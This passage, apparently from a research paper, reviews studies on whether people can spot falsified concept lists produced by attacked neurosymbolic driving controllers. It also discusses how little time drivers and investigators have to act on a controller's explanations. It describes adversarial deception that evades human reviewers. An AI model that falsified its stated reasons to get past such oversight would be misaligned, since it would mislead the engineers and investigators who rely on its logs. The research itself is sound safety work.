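None of these experiments involved a neurosymbolic controller, and only Fan and colleagues tested deliberate deception. Lai and colleagues ran the closest test of whether people can spot falsified symbols. Their three experts did no better than they would have by marking every list of concepts as attacked. The experts saw only the lists, so it is unclear how well they would have done if they had also seen the pictures.

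Time also matters in a moving car. Vadillo and colleagues note that an altered traffic sign has serious consequences only if the driver doesn't take over quickly enough. A driver who sees a red light can brake without reading the controller's reasons, and a robotaxi may have no driver. Engineers and investigators are the most likely to read the log, and they have time to compare it with the video, but they usually do so after the car has acted.
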